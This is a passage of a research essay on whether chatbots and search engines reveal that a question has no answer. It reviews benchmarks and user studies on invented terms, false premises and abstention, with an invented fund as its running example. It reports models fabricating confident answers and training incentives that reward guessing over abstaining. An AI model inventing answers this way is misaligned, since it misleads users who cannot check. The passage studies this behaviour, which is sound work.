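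Neither the lawyers nor Dostert and Kelly's participants had an independent estimate of how much their searches could find. Someone who overestimates this may conclude from an empty result that no answer exists when there is one. The early research therefore gives reason to expect that some people will wrongly explain away an empty result because they are sure that what they want exists, and that others will wrongly trust it because they are sure they searched well.

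### When the search finds something false

Both of those mistakes assume that the search turns up nothing useful. It is worse if an unreliable source covers the question and no reliable one does. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) call search terms "data voids" when the relevant material is limited, non-existent or deeply problematic. Most voids are harmless because hardly anyone searches for the terms. In their fuller report, Golebiewski and boyd describe several ways manipulators exploit the others. Some publish soon after news breaks, before reliable coverage appears. Others invent a term, fill the web with pages that use it, and get people to search for it.

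A swindler could do the same with the Meridian fund. If the caller's associates had built a website for it, the saver's exact-name search would find that site and perhaps nothing else. A search that correctly finds nothing when nobody has written about the fund would then lead the saver to the fraud.

Aslett and colleagues tested what happens when people search online to check dubious news. In five experiments between late 2019 and late 2021, they showed Americans popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, usually within two or three days of publication, and asked whether the main claim was true. Fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the correct answer. The table shows, in percentage points, how encouraging or requiring people to search online changed the share of articles they rated as true.

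| Study | Design | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random groups, with or without encouragement to search | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | The same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (may be chance) |
| 3 | As study 2, with the same articles months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Before and after searching, Covid-19 articles only | +6.7 | +3.0 (may be chance) |
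| 5 | Random groups, with Google searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching made people more inclined to believe false articles in all five studies. In study 2, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated a false article as false or misleading changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had rated it true changed to "false or misleading". Before-and-after designs cannot separate the effect of searching from the effect of answering the same question twice, but searching also increased belief in false articles in the studies with randomly assigned groups. Searching raised belief in true articles too, so some of the effect may be a general increase in belief. In study 1 the two increases were similar, so searching hardly helped people tell true articles from false ones.

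Study 5 suggests why. A browser extension recorded the first ten Google results for many of the participants who had to search. Among people checking a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those checking a true one. Compared with people who did not search, those who saw a substantial share of unreliable sites were more likely to believe the false article, while those who saw only very reliable sites were about as likely to believe it. This does not establish that the search results caused the difference, because Aslett and colleagues did not assign people to good or bad results at random, and people with weaker digital skills were more likely to get bad ones.

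What people saw depended heavily on how they worded the query. About 9% of queries consisted of the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the queries that included this phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that included "famine" without "engineered" did. Someone who copies such a phrase is in much the same position as the saver who searches for the exact name the caller used.

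These experiments give reason not to treat search engines as a reliable baseline, but they have limits. Agreement among the fact-checkers was low, so the verdicts used to score participants are uncertain. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant in two of four studies. The participants were also checking a claim in a finished article, whereas someone who asks an open question about a fund starts with less that could persuade them.

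Search engines can warn users about data voids, but Google has rarely done so. In 2022, Google extended its warnings to searches where its systems lacked confidence in the overall quality of the results. Robertson and colleagues found this banner on 301 of their 1.4 million queries in October 2023, on even fewer in March 2024, and on none in September 2024, although the average quality of the results had hardly changed. A model they trained on Google's banners identified 29 to 58 times as many low-quality voids as Google had marked in October and March. The banners were also inconsistent: when Robertson and colleagues repeated the 301 queries every few hours in June 2024, 40 always produced the banner, 166 never did, and 90 did only some of the time. The queries came from links on social media, so the rates do not describe ordinary searches, but searchers could not conclude from a missing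 banner that the results were sound.

Search engines can also give answers to questions that have none. Google reported in 2022 that a search for "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln" had produced a highlighted box with the correct date of Lincoln's death. The company said it had trained its systems to detect false premises like this one and had reduced the number of boxes in these cases by 40%. A fair comparison between chatbots and search therefore has to include these boxes as well as the voids.

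### What receiving an answer is worth as evidence

How much an answer shows about whether one exists depends on how often the system would have answered anyway. Let *p* be the probability, before asking, that the question has an answer. Let *s* be the chance that the system gives a substantive answer when one exists, and *f* the chance that it gives one when none exists. The system gives a substantive answer to an answerable question with probability *ps*, and to an unanswerable one with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, divides the first of these by their sum:

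probability that an answer exists, given that the system answered = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 questions have answers, so *p* is 0.7. A cautious system gives substantive answers to 90% of the answerable questions and 20% of the others, for a total of 630 + 60 = 690. Of these, 91% are replies to answerable questions. An eager system gives substantive answers to 98% of the answerable questions and 60% of the others, for a total of 686 + 180 = 866. Only 79% of these are replies to answerable questions.

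The same method works for abstentions. The cautious system abstains on 70 answerable and 240 unanswerable questions, and the eager one abstains on 14 answerable and 120 unanswerable questions.

| System (invented numbers) | *s* | *f* | Probability that an answer exists after a substantive answer | After an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| Eager | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
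| Answers everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | It never abstains |

The eager system would seem more helpful to most people because it fails to answer only 2% of answerable questions, but an answer from it is weaker evidence that an answer exists than one from the cautious system. Its rare abstentions are stronger evidence that no answer exists. Whenever *f* equals *s*, receiving an answer leaves the probability at 0.7. Similarly, a search engine returns a list whether or not an answer exists, so the searcher has to learn from what is on the list.

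A user who knows the eager system's *f* will be 79% sure that an answer exists, which is justified, but one who treats it like the cautious system will be 91% sure, which is overconfident. A system that often answers unanswerable questions is less informative, but it misleads users about whether an answer exists only if they underestimate how often it does this.

The result also depends on *p*, which the user brings to the search. *A Study of Information Seeking and Retrieving* (Saracevic, Kantor and colleagues, 1988) treated people's estimates of what is publicly known about a subject as one influence on a search, and also asked professional searchers for their own estimates. If the phone call has made the saver suspicious enough to put *p* at 0.3, an answer from the cautious system raises it to 0.66, and one from the eager system raises it to only 0.41. If the saver has never considered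 that the fund might not exist, *p* starts at 1 and stays there whichever system answers.

The same reasoning applies to a search that finds nothing. Suppose a searcher thinks a single relevant document is as likely to exist as not, and the search doesn't find it. If such searches find the document 20% of the time when it exists, there is still a 44% chance that it exists. A searcher who believed, as the lawyers did, that the rate was 75% would put the chance at 20%.

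The formula gives the probability that an answer exists, but the system may still give a wrong one. The probability that the system's answer is correct is this result multiplied by the chance that the system is right when it answers an answerable question. If that chance is 90% for both systems, a substantive answer is correct 82% of the time from the cautious system and 71% of the time from the eager one. The formula also uses only the fact that the system answered and ignores what the answer contains, although a link to the regulator's entry for the fund would be much better evidence than a bare name.

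Few users can estimate *f*. They learn something about *s* from everyday use, because most people mainly ask about things that exist, such as the population of Tokyo, and can see that the system usually replies. To learn *f*, they would have to ask questions they already knew had no answer and count the replies, as researchers do when they test chatbots.

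## What chatbots do with questions that have no answer

Researchers have tested how often chatbots answer questions that have no answer, using maths problems with missing information, multiple-choice questions without a correct option, and questions about invented diseases and festivals that never took place. Depending on the test, models gave substantive answers between 1% and 98% of the time. The rate varies with the model, the wording of the question and what a web search returns.

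### How often people ask such questions

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) looked for false premises in 8,466 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators judged whether the most popular reply to each question corrected something the asker had assumed. For example, one person asked how power plants store current, and the reply explained that they don't. The annotators found a false premise in 26% of the questions.

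The share is probably lower for everyday questions, because people use this forum to ask about things that puzzle them. Another team counted only 10% on the same forum because it excluded replies that rejected just part of a premise. Yu and colleagues put the share below 5% in Natural Questions, a heavily filtered collection of Google queries. Most false premises are mistakes about things that exist. In a random sample of 50 questions with false premises, only three assumed the existence of something that doesn't exist, such as a block of unusable space on a hard disk. Questions like the saver's may therefore make up about 1.5% of the forum's questions, but this estimate rests on only those three examples.

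Seeking information is one of the main uses of chatbots. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* summarises a 2025 study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in which information seeking grew from 14% to 24% of use. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) found that it made up 22% of 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The donors did paid online work and agreed to share their histories, so they may not be typical users. The share also differs between products. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, it was 34% for ChatGPT and 63% for the search-oriented Perplexity.

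Other kinds of conversation also contain factual claims that may be wrong. *WildClaims* (2025) estimates that 18% to 51% of 3,000 ChatGPT conversations included factual claims that needed checking, depending on the counting method.

None of these studies measured how many questions to chatbots have no answer. If people seek information in 22% of conversations, and between 5% and 25% of those conversations rest on a false premise, then people seek information based on a false premise in about 1 to 6 of every 100 conversations. This is only a rough estimate, because people may ask chatbots different things than they type into Google or post on a forum.

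They may also give chatbots more context. Among Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's longer-term users, the share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first and last three months of use. One of the researchers read 400 such conversations and found that nearly all also included a request. For example, a Nigerian user described paying a large sum to an online seller who had gone silent, and asked what to do. The saver's typed question had no such detail.

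### Invented terms and the wording of the question

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is the largest test of how models respond to questions about things that do not exist. It uses 62,411 invented terms and names, so any information a model gives about one of them is a hallucination.

To invent a term, their program joined pieces of real words and used the result to replace a word in a real term. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule", which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For the names of events, places and creative works, it combined a common pattern with a rarer phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner". This produced 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen searched for each one, with four styles of capitalisation, in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 31,001 that appeared at least once. They then removed some names so that the same patterns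 would not repeat too often.

Finding no match in this collection doesn't prove that a name is invented, and the collection stops in 2023, so Jung and Gonen ran two further checks on a subset of the names. A web search suggested that 4.6% existed and 6.9% had a variant that did, but leaving these out did not change the findings. Two fluent English speakers also rated the invented names about as plausible as rare real terms and names. Some are still odd, such as "Rock The Great Crime" for a creative work, and someone trying to deceive people would probably choose a more natural name.

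Jung and Gonen asked models without web search whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. Another model judged whether each reply abstained, and its judgements agreed with those of four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. For invented terms, the table shows the percentage of replies that did not abstain.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
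|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash treated an invented term as real in 6.3% of replies when asked whether the term existed, and in 41.6% when asked what it meant. Asking what a term means assumes that it exists, and most models tended to accept that assumption. Gemini 3.6 Flash also did worse than its predecessor on three of the four questions, so newer models are not reliably better at this.

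Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about meaning produce more hallucinations than questions about dates and places because many different replies would sound plausible. This fits the Gemini models, but GPT-OSS 20B invented places more often than meanings. Another possible reason is that a reader can sometimes work out what an unfamiliar phrase would mean. "Levamisole dermatitis" is an invented term, but levamisole is a real drug, so it is sensible to read the term as a skin inflammation caused by the drug. Nobody could work out where the condition was discovered. The judge counted an interpretation like this as an abstention only if the reply made clear that it was a guess, so some of the 41.6% may be reasonable interpretations.

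When asked about invented events, places and works, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain in 14.3% of replies about dates and 27.7% of replies about places, but in only 9% of replies about whether the thing existed. The saver's question is more like those about dates and places, because it asks for a specific fact about a named thing. The saver could therefore reduce the risk by asking "Does the Meridian Tidal Income Fund exist?", but would only think to ask this if they already had doubts.

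Differences between models were even larger than differences between wordings. Across all 62,411 inventions, Llama 3.1 8B failed to abstain in 7.3% of replies and Gemma 3 12B in 73.3%, although both are small models that anyone can download. In the Qwen 3 family, the rates generally fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. Specialised training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma treated invented medical terms as real 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general version. But a model for legal work treated 90% of invented legal terms as real, compared with 64% for the model it was built from.

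Llama's low rate is less impressive because it also abstained relatively often on things that exist. Models that abstained on invented things tended to abstain on rare real ones too. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, the correlation between these two abstention rates was 0.78, compared with 0.31 for invented and common things. This suggests that models respond to how unfamiliar a name is, and the names of small, genuine funds can also be unfamiliar. If a chatbot replies that it knows of no such fund, the saver cannot tell whether the fund is invented or just little known.

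Abstentions can also contain hallucinations. Jung and Gonen checked 64 of them by hand and found false or invented claims about related matters in 11. For instance, when they asked about a fictitious "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name, then claimed that a derailment near Atlanta had grounded a flight in 2017.

A model that people already have on their devices did much worse than most of these. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that it made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about a property of something that doesn't exist. That rate was 43 percentage points higher than for a comparable Gemma model and 56 points higher than for a Llama model, so small size alone does not explain it. The model refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. By Bayes' rule, an answer from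 this model is slightly weaker evidence that an answer exists than one from the invented "eager" system. On ordinary factual questions, the model's confidence stayed near 100% almost regardless of whether it was right.

### Other kinds of unanswerable question

Invented names are only one reason a question may have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, which contain over 35,000 unanswerable ones. These include questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details, answers that depend on personal opinion, and answers that had changed since the models' training. The paper tested 20 models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models nearly always abstained on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never on a set of medical cases with missing details. Increasing the size of a Llama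 model from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference on average.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models without web search abstained on 65% of questions with unknown answers and 70% of those with false premises, but on only 28% of underspecified ones. One underspecified question was "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the US state. Asking which one the person meant would have counted as abstaining. Someone who asks how long a visa takes without giving details may therefore be more likely to get an unjustified answer than someone who asks about a fund that doesn't exist.

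One of Xie and colleagues' unanswerable questions, "Who won the 2030 World Cup?", will have an answer by the end of 2030. Some famous open problems in mathematics were solved in 2026. A test that still lists them as unsolved will mark a correct solution as a failure to abstain and reward a model for repeating that nobody knows the answer.

### Abstaining at the right time

A model can do well on unanswerable questions by abstaining often. To test whether models abstain more when the right answer is missing, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues wrote two versions of 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research findings for *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026). One version offered the right answer, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering". The other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one. Eight models answered each version three times.

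The table gives percentages for each model. The middle column is an estimate that follows from the accuracy scores of Wilcox and colleagues.

| Model | Abstained when the right answer was there | Chose the right answer when it was there | Abstained when the right answer was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 | about 34 | 74.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5 | about 30 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3 | about 40 | 47.5 |
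| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | about 44 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | about 56 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0 | about 57 | 8.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2 | about 58 | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0 | about 52 | 1.5 |

When the right answer was available, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Removing that answer raised them by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra.

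Lack of knowledge only partly explains this. A model that can't identify the right answer can't detect that it is missing, but ChatGPT 5.6 Sol chose the right answer about 58% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four answers, so it must have had some information about many of the right answers. When the right answer was removed, it still chose a wrong one 98% of the time.

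ChatGPT Astra was far more cautious. When the right answer was available and it chose to answer, it was right about nine times in ten. But it abstained on most questions it could have answered, so its abstentions are a poor guide to whether a right answer was available.

The underlying questions all have answers in the papers they came from. The test therefore measures how models deal with a bad list of options, not how they deal with a question that nobody could answer, which is harder to measure. Asking a model to choose from a list may also push it towards choosing. Models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed any of them, so some of the supposedly wrong answers may be right.

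Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall that the company launched in October, also uses questions that have answers. It shows how often models guess when they don't know. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers, at 68%, but its net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) was 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Carbon's net score of 54 and its hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable would correctly answer more of a user's questions, but about a quarter of its answers would be wrong, compared with less than a tenth of Carbon's.

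Models have improved on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise to 54 probably understates the improvement.

Claude Fable 5.1 appears cautious on the Arctic questions but too ready to answer these. A model's tendency to abstain evidently varies with the questions, so its abstention rate on one test may not hold on another, let alone on the questions users type.

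### Why models answer anyway

Jung and Gonen link hallucination to training that encourages models to answer even when they are uncertain. They credit this view partly to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang. The incentive is easy to see in the way that many tests award marks. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. A model with a 5% chance of being right should then always guess, because it has nothing to lose. If a wrong answer instead costs *k* points, and the model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing is worthwhile only when

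*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

Artificial Analysis' net score sets *k*, the penalty for a wrong answer, at 1 point, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 points, it would have to be more than 75% likely to be right.

For a question with no answer, *p* is zero, so any penalty for a wrong answer makes abstaining the better choice. But the model has to recognise that the question has no answer, and training only on answerable questions doesn't reward it for learning to do this. Recall and precision, the standard measures for search engines, also don't reward recognising unanswerable questions.

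Training models to reason step by step made them less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in maths and science, where they gave more correct answers. The researchers also tested one model, Tülu 3, after each stage of its training. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example replies and people's preferences, but fell in the last stage, which rewarded final answers that a program could verify. The researchers suspect that rewarding clear-cut answers biases models towards giving them.

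Some reasoning models find the flaw in a question and answer anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five of them unsolvable maths problems, such as finding the value of an expression that contained the undefined symbol ⊗. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the models did so for only 17% to 54% of the problems.

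Liu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an answer. In many of the failed cases, the model could abstain at one of these points and correctly explain what was wrong with the problem. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activity could also distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, in most cases with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. When the researchers used such a classifier to detect flawed problems and prompt the model to abstain, the weakest model's abstention rate rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only one percentage point.

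This method may not help much with the phantom fund because the saver's question, unlike the ⊗ problem, gives a careful reader no clue that something is missing.

More reasoning does not always mean less abstention. When Jung and Gonen raised GPT-OSS 20B from low to medium reasoning effort, it made up a place for 44% of invented terms, down from 73%. They counted only replies that the model finished within its length limit, which may have made the result look better than it was. All eight models in the Arctic test ran at high reasoning effort, yet their abstention rates differed by up to 63 percentage points. Reasoning training may have made the models of 2025 worse at abstaining, but developers can evidently train a reasoning model to abstain.

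### When web search helps

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. Jung and Gonen noticed that searching often helped Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude abstain when asked about invented names, probably because the search found nothing, but they did not measure the effect.

Xie and colleagues gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, with and without a search tool. Search raised the share of answerable questions the models got right from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the share of unanswerable questions they declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate of declining fell by more than half. The average for the other eight fell only slightly, from 52.7% to 50.2%.

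Whether models abstained depended much more on what a search found than on whether they searched. Xie and colleagues had another model sort the documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that suggested there was none. When a search found only documents that seemed to support an answer, models abstained on 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions. When it found only documents suggesting there was no answer, they abstained on 89% to 99%. Documents of this second kind made up 13% to 22% of what the searches retrieved, since people write far less about unanswered questions than about what they know.

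These figures may exaggerate the effect, because a question that attracts only warnings may also be easier to recognise as unanswerable. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents of this kind for every question, abstention rose by only 3.6 points. They suggest that the new documents may have ranked too low for the search to find, or may have been outnumbered by misleading documents.

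The two results are compatible because the questions were different. Jung and Gonen asked about names that appear nowhere, so a search for the exact name can return nothing. Most of Xie and colleagues' questions concerned real things. A search for "How many eggs do tigers lay?" finds plenty about tigers, but few writers mention that tigers do not lay eggs. In the main experiment, the search tool also returned the closest matches from Wikipedia, so the models would have received text even when nothing was relevant. Neither team tested invented names with and without search, which would directly test this explanation.

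If this is right, a chatbot with web search should do well on the saver's question as long as nobody has written about the fund. It would do worse if its search returned pages about similarly named funds and it treated them as relevant. It would probably do worst if the caller's associates had filled the data void with their own website.

More searching does not solve the problem. When Xie and colleagues let the model o4-mini make more searches, up to 19 per question, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while it abstained less and less often on unanswerable ones. Each extra search probably gave it another chance to find something that looked like an answer.

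Very poor search results can be useful. With a collection of miscellaneous web pages that excluded Wikipedia, six models abstained about as often as they did with up-to-date Wikipedia, and more often than with live web search. Models may treat consistently bad matches as a sign that a question has no answer, as a person reading a list of results can.

### How often the saver would get an invented answer

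The complaint that chatbots answer confidently whether or not a question has an answer is roughly true of the on-device model, Gemma 3 12B and, when given a list of options, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Terra. It is false of ChatGPT Astra, which declined to answer most of the Arctic questions even when the right answer was provided. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, it depends on the wording. These tests mostly classify replies as abstentions or answers and do not measure tone. However, a reply with strong enough caveats usually counts as an abstention, so the replies counted as answers give the user little warning.

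The rate the saver would face also depends on the earlier conversation and on the developer's instructions, which users rarely see. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini abstained less on an unanswerable question when it followed a series of answerable ones, as it usually would in an ordinary conversation. Telling six models that abstaining was a valid response raised their average abstention rate from 50% to 60% and lowered their accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

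The results for dates and places suggest that if the chatbot behaved like Gemini 3.6 Flash without web search, between 14% and 28% of people who asked the saver's question would get an invented answer. The others would read that the fund is unknown or may not exist, which is a sign that the question may have no answer. For this model, the prediction that lay users will not notice when a question has no answer can therefore apply only to the minority who get an invented one. At an overreliance rate of 60%, as in the earlier hypothetical example, between 9 and 17 of every 100 people who asked would believe in the fund's supposed owner. If the chatbot invented answers 69% of the time, as the on-device model did, 41 would.

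## Whether users notice that an answer has no basis

The first prediction was that lay users will not notice when a chatbot answers a question that has no answer. A direct test would let people ask a chatbot whatever they liked and record who noticed that its replies to questions with no answer were invented. A second group would look up the same questions with a search engine. No published experiment appears to have let lay users freely ask questions that have no answer, even without the second group. Most of the evidence comes from people who judged false answers to questions that had correct answers.

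Two experiments partly address whether users notice that an answer has no basis. In one, reported in *WikiChat* (2023), 40 people chatted for five turns about a recent topic of their choice, either with GPT-4 or with a slower chatbot that checked facts. Ten participants commented favourably on GPT-4, for instance that it seemed "educated", but they had not noticed numerous plausible errors in those conversations. Participants chose their own questions, but these presumably had answers.

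In the other experiment, reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people questioned AI-generated personas, which are imaginary customers or users that a model plays. The experimenters supplied the unanswerable question rather than letting people choose it, and it was unanswerable only because the persona's data did not cover it. The personas invented answers to unanswerable questions in 52% of cases, and people accepted more than half of these inventions, so more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions led to a false belief.

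### Planted errors and missing sources

Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test of whether people notice baseless answers, reported in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*. In autumn 2023, they recruited 96 American crowd workers for their "answerability study". Each worker read ten questions, each with one reply, and rated their familiarity with the topic, the reply's factual correctness, their confidence in its accuracy and their satisfaction with it. They also explained the satisfaction rating in their own words.

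Łajewska and colleagues took questions from a research collection of search conversations. They chose ones for which only some of the five most relevant passages contained any of the answer, because a chatbot summarising such passages may fill the gaps with something false. They wrote four versions of each reply: true with a valid source, true with no source, false with an invalid source, and false with no source.

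One question was where to combine mountain hiking with visits to wineries famous for Malbec. The true reply recommended Mendoza, Argentina. The false one recommended Penedès, Catalonia, for its "exceptional Malbec wine production", although Penedès produces no Malbec. The invalid source was a real web page about wine tours in Penedès, and workers could open it.

The table gives a p-value for each effect on the workers' ratings. A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the change to the reply had no effect. Łajewska and colleagues counted values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

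| What workers rated | Effect of planted errors | Effect of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 0.014 | 0.664 |
| Confidence in the answer's accuracy | 0.244 | 0.763 |
| Overall satisfaction | 0.306 | 0.394 |

The text of the paper reports no statistically significant effect of any of these changes, which contradicts the p-value of 0.014 in its table. Łajewska (2025) reprints both in the thesis *Grounded and Transparent Response Generation for Conversational Information-Seeking Systems*. The number could be a misprint, or it could be correct but unimportant. With 960 ratings, it implies that the planted errors explained about 0.5% of the variation in the correctness ratings, which is below the 1% minimum Łajewska and colleagues use for a small effect. Their table lists no effect size for this result.

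If the number is right, workers reacted to the errors, but so weakly that their ratings would be almost useless as a warning. Even this weak reaction is uncertain, because a p-value does not show whether workers rated the false replies lower or higher. Łajewska and colleagues also collected 600 of the 960 ratings after analysing the first 360, which makes a low p-value more likely by chance.

The effect of planted errors on all three ratings varied significantly from question to question, so workers probably noticed some errors more than others. Ten questions are too few to show which kinds of error people catch, and another ten might have given a different average effect.

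A missing or invalid source did not measurably lower workers' confidence. By design, half of the 960 replies had no source and a quarter had an invalid one. Only 21 of the workers' comments mentioned a missing source and 11 an invalid one, and most of these comments came with a high satisfaction rating. Workers may have noticed more than they wrote down, since they were asked to comment only on their satisfaction. Even so, users seem unlikely to be very suspicious of a false answer with an irrelevant link.

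Workers were better at noticing one-sided replies. In a separate study, 27 workers read replies to ten broad or controversial questions. Some replies covered several viewpoints equally, some mentioned several but developed only one, and some gave only one. For example, the balanced reply about Watergate's effect on Richard Nixon's legacy included his later rehabilitation as an elder statesman, which the one-sided reply left out. The differences between versions had small to medium effects on workers' ratings of diversity and balance. These effects were statistically significant even though this study had less than a third as many workers as the other.

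A likely reason is that readers can see one-sidedness in the reply itself, at least if they expect a controversial question to have more than one side. A sentence that names the firm behind the Meridian fund gives no such sign of a problem, because it would read the same if the fund were real.

In these experiments, "unanswerable" meant that the retrieved passages covered a question poorly. Correct answers still existed, so workers who knew them could have recognised an error, which is impossible with the phantom fund. The planted errors were also supposed to be isolated and easy to detect, and Łajewska and colleagues expect errors in real conversations to be much harder to spot. The effect of the setting is less clear. Having no personal stake in the questions may have made workers careless, but having to rate the correctness of ten replies in a row may have made them more critical than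 usual.

### When people can tell true from false

Nahar and colleagues' own experiment had a more encouraging result. They showed 599 Americans replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a true and a false reply to each question, and every participant saw equal numbers of true and false replies. Four of the five groups also saw two or four refusals, such as "I'm unable to answer that question."

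On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the true replies 0.82 points more accurate than the false ones. The average across all replies was 3.5, so true replies must have scored about 3.9 and false ones about 3.1. Participants could tell the difference to some extent, but 3.1 is near the middle of the scale, so they had some doubts about the typical false reply without rejecting it.

These participants may have done better than Łajewska and colleagues' workers because of the choice of questions. Nahar and colleagues left out obscure topics, whereas the workers were rather unfamiliar with most of their topics. The saver's question is very obscure, so the workers' results are probably the better guide to it. But the two teams also produced their false replies in different ways, which may explain some of the difference.

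Participants did not prefer a refusal even when they noticed that a reply was probably wrong. They were more satisfied with false replies than with refusals, and they rated unexplained refusals only about 1.2 out of 5. This was partly reasonable, because the questions had answers that the refusals failed to give. The experiment did not include replies such as "There appears to be no such fund", which differs from a refusal because it answers the saver's underlying concern.

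Seeing refusals did not make participants rate the remaining answers as more accurate. A higher rating would have been justified if the refusals had replaced false answers, but half of the system's answers were false in every group. It is therefore unclear whether people would learn to put more trust in a system that refused instead of answering falsely.

Nahar and colleagues found that people with a greater "need for cognitive closure", a desire for definite answers and a dislike of uncertainty, were slightly worse at telling true replies from false ones. The gap between their accuracy ratings of true and false replies was 0.72 points for people with a fairly high need for closure, compared with 0.93 for people with a fairly low one.

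### What people judge by instead

People who cannot judge an answer by its content may judge it by how easy it is to read. Psychologists call the ease of processing a statement its fluency. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read. Smooth prose could have a similar effect, and chatbots write as smoothly about things that do not exist as about real ones. But legible text and well-written prose are different kinds of fluency, so this experiment alone cannot show how much a chatbot's style matters.

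Comments from the crowd workers in Łajewska and colleagues' study suggest that style matters to users. When workers praised a reply's coherence, fluency, naturalness, detail or logic, they gave it a high satisfaction rating in 178 of 185 cases. This proves little on its own, because workers gave most replies high ratings, and people can be satisfied with an answer without believing it.

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed 21 workers pairs of replies to the same question and asked which they trusted more. In each pair, one reply drew on relevant passages that covered the question well, while the other covered only one aspect or came from the model's memory alone. When workers saw only the replies, they trusted the better one more in 84 of 300 comparisons. In the rest, they trusted the worse one more or trusted both equally.

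Workers often said they preferred the worse reply because it was clearer or more practical. Specific examples also tended to increase their trust, whether or not the examples were accurate. An invented answer that names a firm and a launch year would appeal for the same reasons, because it is clear and specific and gives the saver someone to contact.

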